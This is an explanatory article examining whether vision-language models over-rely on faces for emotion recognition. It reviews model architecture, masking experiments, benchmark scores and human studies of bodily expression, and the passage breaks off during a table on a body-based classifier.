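# Do vision-language models rely too much on faces? Attention, masking experiments and shortcut learning

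## How a vision-language model processes a picture of a person

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text. People use them to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene, including the people in it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a man on a bench with slumped shoulders and a lowered head, and asks, "What does this person feel?" The model answers "Sadness". The user then covers the man's face with a grey block, leaving the slumped shoulders visible, and repeats the question. If the model now answers "Neutral", its first answer probably depended on the face, though the slump alone may also have been too little evidence.

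Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy of a Feeling*, ran roughly this comparison with models from Google and Meta on large collections of photographs and reported a persistent bias towards the face. Do vision-language models rely on the face more than the evidence in a picture warrants? When the face is hidden, do they use posture and gesture?

### From pixels to visual tokens

The model first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, can classify images from a plain sequence of such patches. An image of H×W pixels, cut into patches of P×P pixels, gives HW/P² patches. Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, uses patches of 14×14 pixels, so a 560×560 image becomes a 40×40 grid of 1,600 patches, according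 to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). The model turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector and adds numbers that mark the patch's position in the image.

These vectors then pass through the image encoder, a stack of layers in which every patch can exchange information with every other. By the end, the vector for a patch of shoulder may carry some information about the mouth. Face masking covers the detected face with a uniform block before the image enters the model, so it removes the facial information from every vector, whereas deleting the face's vectors after the encoder could leave some of that information in the vectors for other patches.

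Most encoders are trained to match pictures to captions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this training loses fine-grained information about where things are, so Meta's developers also pass on features from five earlier layers of the encoder. The position of a hand relative to a hip is this kind of information. The developers also blurred the faces in all the training images, which makes Llama's habits hard to explain simply by exposure to clear facial expressions.

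The encoder outputs visual tokens, vectors that each represent one or more patches of the image. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896×896 pixels and condenses its 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens, so each token represents an area of 56×56 pixels (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). If a standing person fills the height of the image, the head is about an eighth of that height, or 112 pixels, and gets about four tokens. A hand may get one. The report warns that small objects can disappear at this resolution and describes an optional procedure that cuts the image into crops and encodes each one separately. When a person is far away in a crowd, a gesture can be lost before the language model processes the tokens.

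### Two ways to connect the picture to the question

The language model receives the user's question as a sequence of text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers have settled on two designs for combining these with the visual tokens.

In Llama 3.2 Vision, the visual tokens stay outside the text sequence. Meta added a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model, where the text tokens draw information from the visual tokens. The visual tokens don't change after they leave the encoder. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) credit Flamingo, an early vision-language model, with popularizing this design, and note that the lack of updates may keep the model from refining what it has extracted from the image.

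Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models place the visual tokens in the text sequence, as if they were words. Every layer then processes and updates the visual tokens along with the text tokens. Böhle and colleagues call this the dominant approach. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that merges each 2×2 group of encoder features into one visual token and adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), IBM's Granite models also feed in visual features at several layers.

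The choice of design seems to matter less than commonly thought. When Böhle and colleagues trained both designs the same way, cross-attention performed within a few percent of the other design on most benchmarks. None of those benchmarks tested whether a model can tell what a person feels, so the results don't show whether one design relies on faces more than the other.

In a language model of this kind, a token can usually draw only on tokens that come before it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 also lets image tokens draw on one another in both directions. If the picture precedes the question, the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so any shift from the face of the man on the bench to his posture must come from how the later text tokens draw on the image. Instructions placed before the picture can change the visual tokens in Qwen or Gemma,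 but not in Llama 3.2.

Information can also be lost between the vision encoder and the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* tested Llama-3.2-11B on scatter plots, using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the distance between two points from the model's internal vectors. Probes on the encoder's vectors were right every time, but probes on the language model's vectors failed. Scatter plots are very different from pictures of people, but the result shows that a wrong answer about posture doesn't necessarily mean the encoder missed the posture.

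### The attention formula

Both designs combine tokens with the same operation, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q is a table of queries, with one row for each token that receives information, such as a token of the question. K is a table of keys, with one row for each token that can supply information, such as a visual token. V holds the values, which are the content each supplying token passes on. The model computes all three by multiplying token vectors by matrices learned in training.

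The product QKᵀ (the T means that K is transposed, so its rows become columns) gives one score for every pair of query and key, which is high where the two match. The letter d is the length of the query and key vectors. Longer vectors produce more widely spread scores, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this division, nearly all the attention weight could land on a single token early in training, which makes learning harder. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers.

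For example, the token "feel" might have a score of 2 with a visual token on the face, 1 with one on the shoulder and 0 with one on the wall behind. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their sum to get attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors multiplied by these weights, so the face token contributes little, despite its large weight, if its value vector is close to zero.

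Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel. These are called heads, and each uses different matrices. A single heatmap of the model's attention is therefore usually an average over many heads, and sometimes also over layers and words.

Softmax also makes the attention weights sum to 1. In Llama's cross-attention layers, all of that weight goes to visual tokens, even when the word being processed is "the". In Qwen and Gemma, it is split between visual and text tokens, so a weight of 0.05 on a face does not mean the same thing in the two designs. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports that some visual tokens in Llama-3.2-11B receive high weights whatever the question. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks when they carry no relevant content.

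### Shortcuts, and three claims about faces

Much of the worry about faces is that they may act as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use. In its best-known example, an image classifier can score very well on photographs of cows but fail on a cow at the beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and it had learned to detect the grass.

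A face is a less clear case of a shortcut than the grass around a cow, because an expression is part of how people show emotion. If the face is a shortcut, the problem would be that the model treats one real cue as if it were the only one.

Saying that a model "relies too much on faces" usually means claiming that it attends to faces, that its answers depend on them, and that this dependence is a fault. A model can attend to faces without its answers depending on them, and any such dependence may not be a fault.

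To show that a model attends to faces, researchers need to read its attention weights, which requires a model whose developers have published its parameters. Saim and colleagues tested several models but made attention maps only for Llama-3.2-11B; outsiders cannot read the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers also need a baseline for comparison. In Llama's grid of 1,600 patches, the head of a figure that fills the frame covers about 25, or 1.6%. Evenly spread attention would give the head that same share, so the relevant measure is how much more than 1.6% it receives.

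To show that a model's answer causally depends on the face, researchers have to change the face, leave the rest of the picture alone and record whether the answer changes. Face masking does this, but a grey block is unusual in a photograph and may itself affect the answer. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would show how much of the change comes from the block. Researchers can also test the model with a cue conflict, an image in which face and body express different emotions, so that the answer shows which one the model used. Attention weights can't replace these tests, because later layers may ignore information from a heavily weighted token, and the encoder may already have spread facial information to tokens outside the face.

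Whether a model relies too much on faces depends on how it ought to use them, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution to a task is "in the eye of the beholder". A model should use the face when it is the best evidence in the picture, and a lower score after masking may show only that this evidence has been removed. To show over-reliance, a study needs masked pictures in which the body still carries enough information and a model that still gets them wrong. The most convincing evidence that enough information remains is that people can answer correctly from the same masked pictures. Saim and colleagues acknowledge that masking left little to go on in some of their images, and that human annotators would also struggle with some of them. It is also not obvious that a model should give face and body equal weight. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactions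 between faces and visual context in emotion perception* that several theoretical traditions give the face priority in human emotion perception too.

Saim and colleagues move rather quickly from the maps of one model to inferring "an architectural limitation that explains the performance degradation" on masked images. The maps alone cannot establish that. The claim also fits poorly with their finding that a more detailed prompt raised the same, unmodified model's scores on masked images.

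### What the labels mean

Tests rarely score a model on a free description of a feeling. Saim and colleagues used seven labels: Happiness, Sadness, Anger, Fear, Disgust, Surprise and Neutral. The first six come from the psychologist Paul Ekman. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes his best-known study, in which members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea posed expressions for situations such as the death of a child, and Americans recognised them with high accuracy. Many researchers took this as evidence for six basic emotions with universal facial signals.

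The seven labels come from research on faces, which makes them a little odd for a test of bodies. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, early research often left out pride and shame because they have a bodily expression but no facial one. Reducing richer annotations to seven labels also loses detail. EMOTIC, one of the photo collections Saim and colleagues used, has 26 categories. They counted fatigue and yearning as Sadness, and confidence and anticipation as Neutral. A model that detects confidence in an upright stance must therefore output "Neutral" to be marked correct.

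Researchers disagree about whether facial expressions reveal feelings at all. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in 2019 that the link is weak and variable. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* reports this position with approval, but grants that smiles accompany happiness more often than chance would predict. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that, of 13 emotion categories, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability. By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to videos and found that expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite very large individual differences.

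Tests of vision-language models do not need to establish what the person in a picture actually feels, as long as the labels are not read as facts about inner states. In BESST, a set of laboratory photographs of people with masked faces, the label is the emotion the person was told to enact. In EMOTIC and HECO, two collections of everyday scenes, it is an annotation added to the photograph. An answer to "What does this person feel?" counts as correct if it matches the instruction or the annotation.

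### How the scores work

Everyday photographs contain many happy people and few disgusted ones, so a model can have high accuracy even if it recognizes disgust poorly. Researchers therefore compute scores for each emotion and average them. For sadness, precision is the share of the model's "Sadness" answers that are right, and recall is the share of sad photographs that the model labels "Sadness". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

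Given 80 happy photographs and 20 sad ones, a model might label all the happy ones correctly but also answer "Happiness" for 15 of the sad ones.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 80/95 = 84% | 80/80 = 100% | 91% |
| Sadness | 5/5 = 100% | 5/20 = 25% | 40% |
| Average | 92% | 62.5% | 66% |

The model's accuracy is 85%, even though it misses three quarters of the sad people. Its average recall is 62.5%, and its macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, is 66%. Both averages count the rare emotion as heavily as the common one.

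Average recall and accuracy are nearly equal when a collection has about the same number of pictures of each emotion. On BESST, for example, Saim and colleagues report 57.9% accuracy and 58.0% average recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With seven equally common labels, a model that answered "Neutral" for every picture would have an average recall of 14.3%, the same as random guessing, and a macro-averaged F1 of only 3.6%.

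## What happens to emotion recognition when faces are hidden

In September 2025, Saim and colleagues published scores for three vision-language models on everyday photographs, with the faces visible and with every detected face covered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-3-12B (both 2025) and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B (2024) lost between 27% and 53% of their F1 scores when the faces were covered. This is direct evidence that hiding faces changes the models' answers, but much weaker evidence that the models rely on faces too much.

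### The photographs, the mask and the scores

The photographs came from HECO and EMOTIC. According to its website, HECO has 9,385 images, taken from film clips, the internet and datasets of people interacting with objects, with emotion labels for 19,781 people. Saim and colleagues counted HECO's label Excitement as Happiness and its label Peace as Neutral. HECO has no neutral label, so the answer "Neutral" is correct for its images only if the annotators labeled the person Peace.

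EMOTIC is larger, with 23,571 images and 34,320 labelled people, and one person can have several of its 26 labels. Saim and colleagues merged eight of these labels into Sadness, five into Happiness, five into Neutral, and two each into Anger, Fear and Disgust. They kept Surprise as it was, and their published mapping leaves out the remaining label, sympathy. Each person also needed a single dominant emotion. They explain how they matched labelled bodies to detected faces, but not how they chose one emotion when a person had several.

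To hide the faces, they used YuNet, a small neural network that draws a rectangle around each face it detects and gives the rectangle a confidence score. They kept up to 20 rectangles per image, each with a confidence of at least 0.5, and filled each one with a single colour. They covered whole faces because covering only the eyes or the mouth is unreliable when people are far away or facing sideways. A rectangle also hides anything else inside it, so if the man on the bench rests his cheek on his hand, it hides part of the hand and some of the tilt of his head.

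The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores, in percent, under the naive prompt, which asks for one of the seven labels with no guidance on bodily cues.

| Photographs | Model | Face visible | Face masked | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECO | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 45% |
| HECO | Llama-3.2-11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 45% |
| HECO | Gemma-3-12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 53% |
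| EMOTIC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 45% |
| EMOTIC | Llama-3.2-11B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 27% |
| EMOTIC | Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 35% |

The models were not good at this task even with the faces visible. Gemini scored around 90% on Happiness in HECO, but its overall F1 was 30.6%, so it did badly on most other emotions.

The relative losses also understate the effect of masking, because they are measured from zero rather than from the level of guessing. Under the naive prompt, Gemini's average recall on EMOTIC fell from 25.1% to 15.9%, close to the 14.3% that guessing would give. Masking therefore removed about 85% of Gemini's advantage over guessing. The same calculation for the other five rows gives losses of 62% to 78%.

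Saim and colleagues also found that the models answered "Neutral" more often after masking. Their explanation is that posture is less distinctive than a facial expression, so the models fall back on "Neutral" when uncertain. The HECO scores fit the increase in "Neutral" answers. Gemma's average recall fell from 31.7% to 18.2%, while its precision fell less steeply, from 37.0% to 29.2%, as one would expect if it named expressive emotions less often but was still right in a fair share of those cases.

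A "Neutral" answer here could be a judgement that the person is calm, or it could be the closest available label to "I can't tell", which was not an option. A similar fallback occurs in tests of faces alone. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs of faces. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right only about 23% of the time, against 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers traced most of the errors to blurry images, which the two OpenAI models tended to label "neutral". More "Neutral" answers after masking may therefore be a general response to poor evidence. They don't show that a model misread the posture, or that it didn't use the posture at all.

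### Other reasons for the scores to fall

The labels favour the face because the annotators could see it. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (2020) describes how workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform saw each photograph with a red box around one person and selected every emotion that applied to that person in context. If the man on the bench had been smiling, they would probably have chosen happiness or pleasure despite his slumped shoulders. Once a block covers the smile, "Sadness" is a sensible reading of what remains, but it counts as an error.

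Saim and colleagues checked photographs by hand and judged a substantial proportion unsuitable for recognizing emotion from the body, because the person was far away, stood in a crowd, faced the wrong way or was barely visible below the neck. In other photographs, the label seems to come from the situation. Their example is someone labelled sad for standing alone in the rain, whose posture shows no particular sadness. The mask leaves the rain in the picture, so even a correct answer on a masked photograph doesn't prove that the model used posture.

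The prompt changed along with the image. For masked images, the naive prompt told the model to classify emotions "apart from masked areas" and to ignore anyone whose face was not masked. This was presumably meant to direct the model to the right person, but neither version of the prompt identifies an individual, and a group photograph may contain several masked people with different labels. In the paper's own example, a photograph of a snowboarder in mid-air, the naive prompt produced the label "Neutral" and a remark about a partially visible person who was probably watching the action. The structured prompt produced "Happiness" and a description of the jump. With the naive prompt, the model seems to have labelled somebody else rather than misread the snowboarder's body.

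YuNet also missed some faces, especially in crowds of people who were turned away. Since Saim and colleagues matched labelled bodies to masked faces, most of the missed faces probably belonged to bystanders, not to the labelled person. But a bystander's visible smile can still influence the answer, even if the prompt says to ignore it. If the missed face belonged to the labelled person, the prompt told the model to ignore the person it had to classify.

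It is hard to know by how many points the change of wording lowered the score. Other work on facial emotion suggests that wording can have a large effect. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which models rate 2,500 computer-generated portraits on 40 emotions. When the prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, the models' ratings agreed with those of human experts no better than random ratings did, and the paper argues that this way of measuring had hidden the models' real ability. Nobody has shown that the naive prompt for masked images had an effect of that size, but the comparison between masked and unmasked photographs would be cleaner if both had used the same prompt.

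The experiment also had no control mask elsewhere in the picture, and blocks can themselves impair a model's output. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters described ordinary images, and 33% of its descriptions mentioned things that weren't there. This rose to 46% under one setting that blacked out parts of the images, but fell to 28% under a comparable setting that used blur. The effect was not consistent, since a stronger blackout setting gave 34%. Most of the models in that study changed only gradually under such treatment.

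Marks that hide almost nothing seem to have little effect on emotion recognition. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) drew a red circle on the face in video frames to guide a model towards the expression. F1 fell from 24.5% to 23.9%, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar look of the altered images. A solid block changes the image more than a circle does, but Saim and colleagues measured losses of 6 to 16 points, and the strangeness of the block is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

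The most serious omission is a human score on the same masked photographs, because people also do worse when they see less of a face. *Impact of partial occlusion of the face on multisensory emotion perception* notes that a medical mask covers about 65% of the face and reviews several studies in which such masks made emotions harder to recognize. In *Effects of Interoceptive Awareness on Recognition of and Sensitivity to Emotions*, masks impaired the recognition of anger, sadness, fear and surprise. Participants often mistook fear for surprise and disgust for anger, pairs that look alike around the eyes. The masks hid part of the evidence, so these results don't mean that people take a shortcut.

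*Robust emotion recognition for complex environments* found a similar decline in classifiers that had only faces to work with. It placed random black rectangles on photographs of faces and tested four trained classifiers. All four got worse as the rectangles grew, although the best still had 79% accuracy with 30% of the face covered. Since these classifiers had no body to look at, a failure to use body cues cannot explain the decline.

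For these reasons, a lower score doesn't by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut. But lost information cannot explain the whole drop, because the structured prompt raised the scores of all three models on the same masked photographs. The photographs must still have contained usable evidence, and the models used it poorly with the naive prompt. It is unknown how much of the drop that poor use explains.

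### Separating lost information from unused information

A better experiment would start by showing one group of volunteers only the masked photographs and keeping those that most of the group still gave the original label. A second group would then label the selected photographs, in case some had been selected by luck. If the second group got, say, 85% right, the photographs must contain enough information to identify the emotion without the face, though some of it may come from the scene.

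The model would receive each selected photograph in three versions: unaltered, with a block over the face, and with an equally large block over a stretch of wall or sky. Each version would have the same question, an outline around the person, and the option to answer "cannot tell". Suppose the model gets 60% right on the unaltered photographs, 56% with the wall or sky covered, and 30% with the face covered. About 4 of the 30 points lost could be due to the block itself, wherever it is placed. The other 26 come from hiding the face in photographs where people can recognize the emotion without it.

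This would still not show whether the model can read posture at all. A model that never learned what slumped shoulders suggest would fail even if it didn't favour the face. Asking about the posture directly is one way to check. If a model correctly describes slumped shoulders and a lowered head, and infers sadness when given that description as text, but answers "Neutral" to the masked photograph, it has the necessary abilities but fails to combine them. Placing the cut-out person on a plain background would show how much the scene had helped.

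Saim and colleagues did use one element of this design, comparing masked and unmasked versions of the same photographs. The newest test doesn't include that comparison.

### Degraded faces and the models of 2026

In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) built MIME, a benchmark of 2,000 video clips with the same seven emotion labels. They blurred the face lightly in some clips, leaving its general layout visible, and degraded it more severely in others. They also removed the sound from some clips and the picture from others. They tested seven models, mostly from 2026, and framed the task so that a model describes the available face, body, scene and sound before naming the emotion, which is closer to a structured prompt than to a naive one.

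The silent clips are the closest equivalent to the masking experiment because the model can use only the picture. The table shows percentage accuracy on these clips.

| Model | Face intact | Face lightly blurred | Face heavily degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.8 | 38.0 | 48.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 46.0 | 35.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.5 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
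| GPT-5 mini | 31.8 | 23.1 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.0 | 20.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 21.8 | 19.2 | 35.9 |

These numbers make no sense as a measure of what blurring does. All seven models scored higher on heavily degraded faces than on lightly blurred ones, and six of the seven also did better on them than on intact faces. This is probably because each column contains different clips, and the clips with lightly blurred faces may have been harder. The percentages that Jia and colleagues report fit groups of about 158 to 400 clips, and the seven groups add up to roughly 2,000, the size of the whole benchmark.

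The clips with sound show no consistent pattern either. Qwen3.5-plus fell from 48.1% with intact faces to 44.9% and then 40.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash rose from 46.1% to 51.0% and then dipped to 49.4%. All three GPT models did best on the clips with no picture. GPT-5 mini was right on 50.0% of those but only 27.1% of the complete clips.

Jia and colleagues conclude that body language and scene compensate for a degraded face. This may well be true, but they didn't compare the same clips in each condition, so their scores aren't enough to establish it. The scores do show that a degraded face doesn't always reduce a model to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash was right on 48.4% of the silent clips with heavily degraded faces, possibly by using posture, scene, movement or whatever was left of the face. Four of the seven models are "nano", "mini" or "flash" versions, which developers offer as faster and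 cheaper alternatives to their larger models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

### Visible teeth

In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for a possible shortcut within the face, without covering any part of it. One annotator marked whether teeth were visible in each of 3,500 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the internet. The researchers then compared how well ten vision-language models and ViT-FER, a classifier trained on facial expressions, did on photographs with and without visible teeth.

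Nearly all the models did worse when no teeth were visible. The best model, which the paper calls GPT-4o, had an average recall of 56% with visible teeth and 45% without. ViT-FER's fell from 46% to 39%. Some small models did not follow this trend. SmolVLM, for instance, was slightly worse than ViT-FER on photographs with teeth but better on those without. Tsangko and colleagues call this a "relative boost", which may just mean that SmolVLM's score fell less than ViT-FER's.

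The system called GPT-4o is actually GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, according to the paper's list of models and full table of results. It was also the only model given a long structured prompt, which asked for a description of facial features as well as an emotion, so the prompt may partly explain its lead over the other models.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AffectNet and measured an accuracy of 12.7%, about the level of guessing, whereas GPT-4o-mini reached 52.6% on the AffectNet photographs used by Tsangko and colleagues. The smaller model is unlikely to be four times as good at reading faces. The prompt seems a more plausible explanation, since Tsangko and colleagues told the model never to refuse and to make its best guess when uncertain. If so, some of the "neutral" answers that Zhang and colleagues attributed to blurry images may have more to do with the prompt they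 used.

Visible teeth are a real clue in these photographs, as the counts for each emotion show.

| Emotion | Teeth visible | Teeth not visible | Share with visible teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 378 | 122 | 76% |
| Fear | 329 | 171 | 66% |
| Disgust | 309 | 191 | 62% |
| Surprise | 274 | 226 | 55% |
| Anger | 196 | 304 | 39% |
| Sadness | 146 | 354 | 29% |
| Neutral | 112 | 388 | 22% |

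But GPT-4o-mini must have used much more than the presence of teeth. A model that answered "Happiness" whenever teeth were visible and "Neutral" whenever they weren't would be right on 378 + 388 of the 3,500 photographs, or 22%, compared with 14% for guessing.

The gap between the two groups could also simply reflect stronger expressions in the photographs with visible teeth. A happy person with visible teeth is probably smiling more broadly than one with closed lips, and a frightened person with an open mouth probably looks more frightened. Stronger expressions are easier for anyone to classify. Tsangko and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people rated smiling faces as more positive and more aroused when the teeth were visible. The uneven counts in the table don't produce the gap directly, because average recall gives each emotion equal weight. To isolate the effect of teeth,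 researchers would have to edit them in or out of the same photograph.

Tsangko and colleagues also tried to find out what drives the model's answers by asking it. For each photograph, GPT-4o-mini reported features such as raised eyebrows, open lips and visible teeth, along with two ratings: valence, which is how positive the expression is, and arousal, which is how intense it is. The researchers then fitted a linear regression of the form

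valence = b₀ + b₁ × (eyebrows raised) + b₂ × (teeth visible) + …

where each feature is 1 if the model reported it and 0 if it didn't. Each coefficient b is the change in valence that goes with one feature when the others stay the same. The reported features accounted for 72% of the variation in valence and 77% of the variation in arousal (R² of .72 and .77). Tsangko and colleagues take this as a sign of a consistent mapping from visual signals to ratings.

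The high R² is weak evidence of what the model used, because the features and the ratings come from the same written answer. The sample answer in the prompt puts the emotion first, then the features, then the ratings. If GPT-4o-mini followed that order, it had already written "Happiness" before it reported any teeth, and it could generate both the features and the ratings to fit that label. The ratings do track the label closely, since a simple classifier that saw only valence and arousal could recover the model's emotion label 78% of the time. We would expect a high R² from a self-consistent answer, whether or not it describes the face correctly.

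The descriptions were often wrong. GPT-4o-mini's reports about teeth matched the human annotator's on only 69% of the photographs, while random guessing would match on about half. These reports are therefore a poor proxy for what the model's image encoder detected.

The sample answer may also have suggested some of the pattern. It describes a happy face with fully visible teeth, raised eyebrows and a valence of 0.85. In the regression, raised eyebrows had the largest coefficient for valence, at .64. The model may have learned this link from faces or copied it from the sample answer.

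The coefficient for visible teeth was only .08 for valence and .16 for arousal, but the regression also includes open lips, an open mouth and whether the model mentioned teeth in its reasoning. These features tend to occur together, so the regression can divide their shared effect among them fairly arbitrarily. For valence, an open mouth had a negative coefficient (−.20), while fully open lips had a positive one (.23). Neither the small coefficients for teeth nor the large R² is therefore good evidence about whether the model relies on a shortcut.

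The cases in which GPT-4o-mini reported teeth that weren't visible are more suggestive. Average recall dropped to 33%, and the model labelled most of these faces "Happiness", including every surprised one. Tsangko and colleagues infer that the model goes from teeth to a smile to happiness. It is just as possible that the model first classifies a face as happy, perhaps from a closed-mouth smile, and then adds teeth to the description because happy faces usually show them. Accuracy in these cases was 61%, compared with 50% for faces whose teeth the model correctly reported as hidden. High accuracy with low average recall suggests that many of the faces were happy, and that the model often identified the emotion correctly despite misreporting the teeth.

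A general preference for "Happiness" could produce the same errors. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, tested trained classifiers, commercial software and vision-language models, including SmolVLM and Google's PaliGemma, on four collections of acted expressions. All the systems answered "happiness" too often. The vision-language models did so most, and their F1 scores for fear and anger were often close to zero. A model that answers "Happiness" too often on all kinds of faces will also do so on faces where it wrongly reports teeth, so the mistake about teeth need not be the cause.

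## Reading the body without a face: people, trained classifiers and vision-language models

People recognize anger, fear, happiness and sadness in posed bodies with blurred faces about nine times out of ten, so a model that ignores the body misses usable information about these emotions. Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse on a similar but harder set of pictures. This seems to be partly because they read bodies poorly, even when no face is visible.

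### What people recognize in a body

The man on the bench has a typical sad posture. According to Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data*, sadness typically shows in bowed shoulders, a forward-leaning trunk and a lowered head. Angry people tend to square their shoulders and clench their fists, frightened people draw in their elbows or crouch, and happy people hold themselves upright and open. But many of the signs in this survey are movements, such as trembling, clapping or pacing, so still images give both people and models fewer cues than everyday life does.

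De Gelder and Van den Stock (2011), in *The Bodily Expressive Action Stimulus Test (BEAST)*, measured how well people recognize emotions from bodies in still images. They photographed 46 non-professional actors against a white background and gave them scenarios to act out: a quarrel for anger, a pursuing attacker for fear, a reunion with an old friend for happiness, and the death of a close friend for sadness. They then removed the colour from the 254 pictures, blurred the faces and showed each picture for four seconds to 19 raters, who had to choose one of the four emotions. The table shows how often the raters gave each answer, in percent.

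| Emotion posed | "Anger" | "Fear" | "Happiness" | "Sadness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Fear | 1.5 | 93.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Happiness | 5.6 | 5.7 | 85.4 | 3.2 |
| Sadness | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 97.8 |

Overall, the raters were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

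Happiness was the hardest emotion to recognize, although it is usually the easiest to recognize in a face. *Are Face Masks a Problem for Emotion Recognition?* also found that when people saw whole bodies, medical masks made happiness harder to recognize but made little difference for most other emotions. To show happiness, the actors had imagined meeting a long-lost friend and stretched out their arms, a gesture that can mean several things without a smile. Covering the face should therefore reduce a model's accuracy more on happy people than on sad ones, even if the model reads bodies as well as people do.

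People's accuracy on BEAST is probably close to the best they can do at recognizing emotions from the body alone. The actors were trying to make their emotions recognizable, and the raters had only four options. De Gelder and Van den Stock also left out disgust, because a pilot study had shown that it was hard to recognize without the face.

The body is sometimes a better guide to spontaneous emotion than the face. Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, tested this with pictures of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a high-stakes point, according to a summary by the Australian university UNSW (2012). People who saw only the bodies could tell the positive situations from the negative ones, but people who saw only the faces could not. When the face and body were shown together,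 the task became easy again, and viewers believed they could see the emotion in the face.

The researchers also combined mismatched faces and bodies. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that people mostly went by the body. They saw a winner's face on a loser's body as negative and a loser's face on a winner's body as positive.

The main result of *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions* has held up fairly well. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat it. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues again found a clear difference between people's ratings of winning and losing bodies (t(13) = 5.34, p = 0.0001). Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin (2026), in *I react to bodies but not faces*, ran five experiments and found the effect again for judgements of positive and negative emotion, but only partly extended it to other tasks. FORRT records their outcome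 as mixed.

At the peak of an emotion, then, a model that relied on the face would be using the worse evidence. Todorov told Princeton University that the face "tells us much less than we think". The tennis pictures can't support such a general claim, because winners and losers may make the same grimace at the decisive moment but different expressions in everyday situations. People can't always tell good feelings from bad ones by the body either. The BEAST raters mistook anger for happiness four times as often as for sadness, though both mistakes were rare.

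### A classifier that learned to use the body

Neural networks can learn to use this information too. In *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body*, Kegkeroglou, Filntisis and Maragos (2023) worked with 1,102 YouTube videos of 63 children aged 4 to 14, each video labeled with one or more of eight emotions, such as curiosity, fear and frustration. They used software to draw a medical mask on every child's face, then compared how well a neural network recognized the emotions from the face, the body or both.

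Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is roughly the probability that the network scores a video that shows a given emotion higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

| What the network received | Score |
|---|---|
| Face without a mask | 0.769 |
| Face with a mask | 0.733 |
| Body with the face blacked out | 0.736 |
| Whole person without a mask | 0.759 |
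| Whole person with a mask | 0.758 |
| Masked face and faceless body, processed separately and combined | 0.768 |

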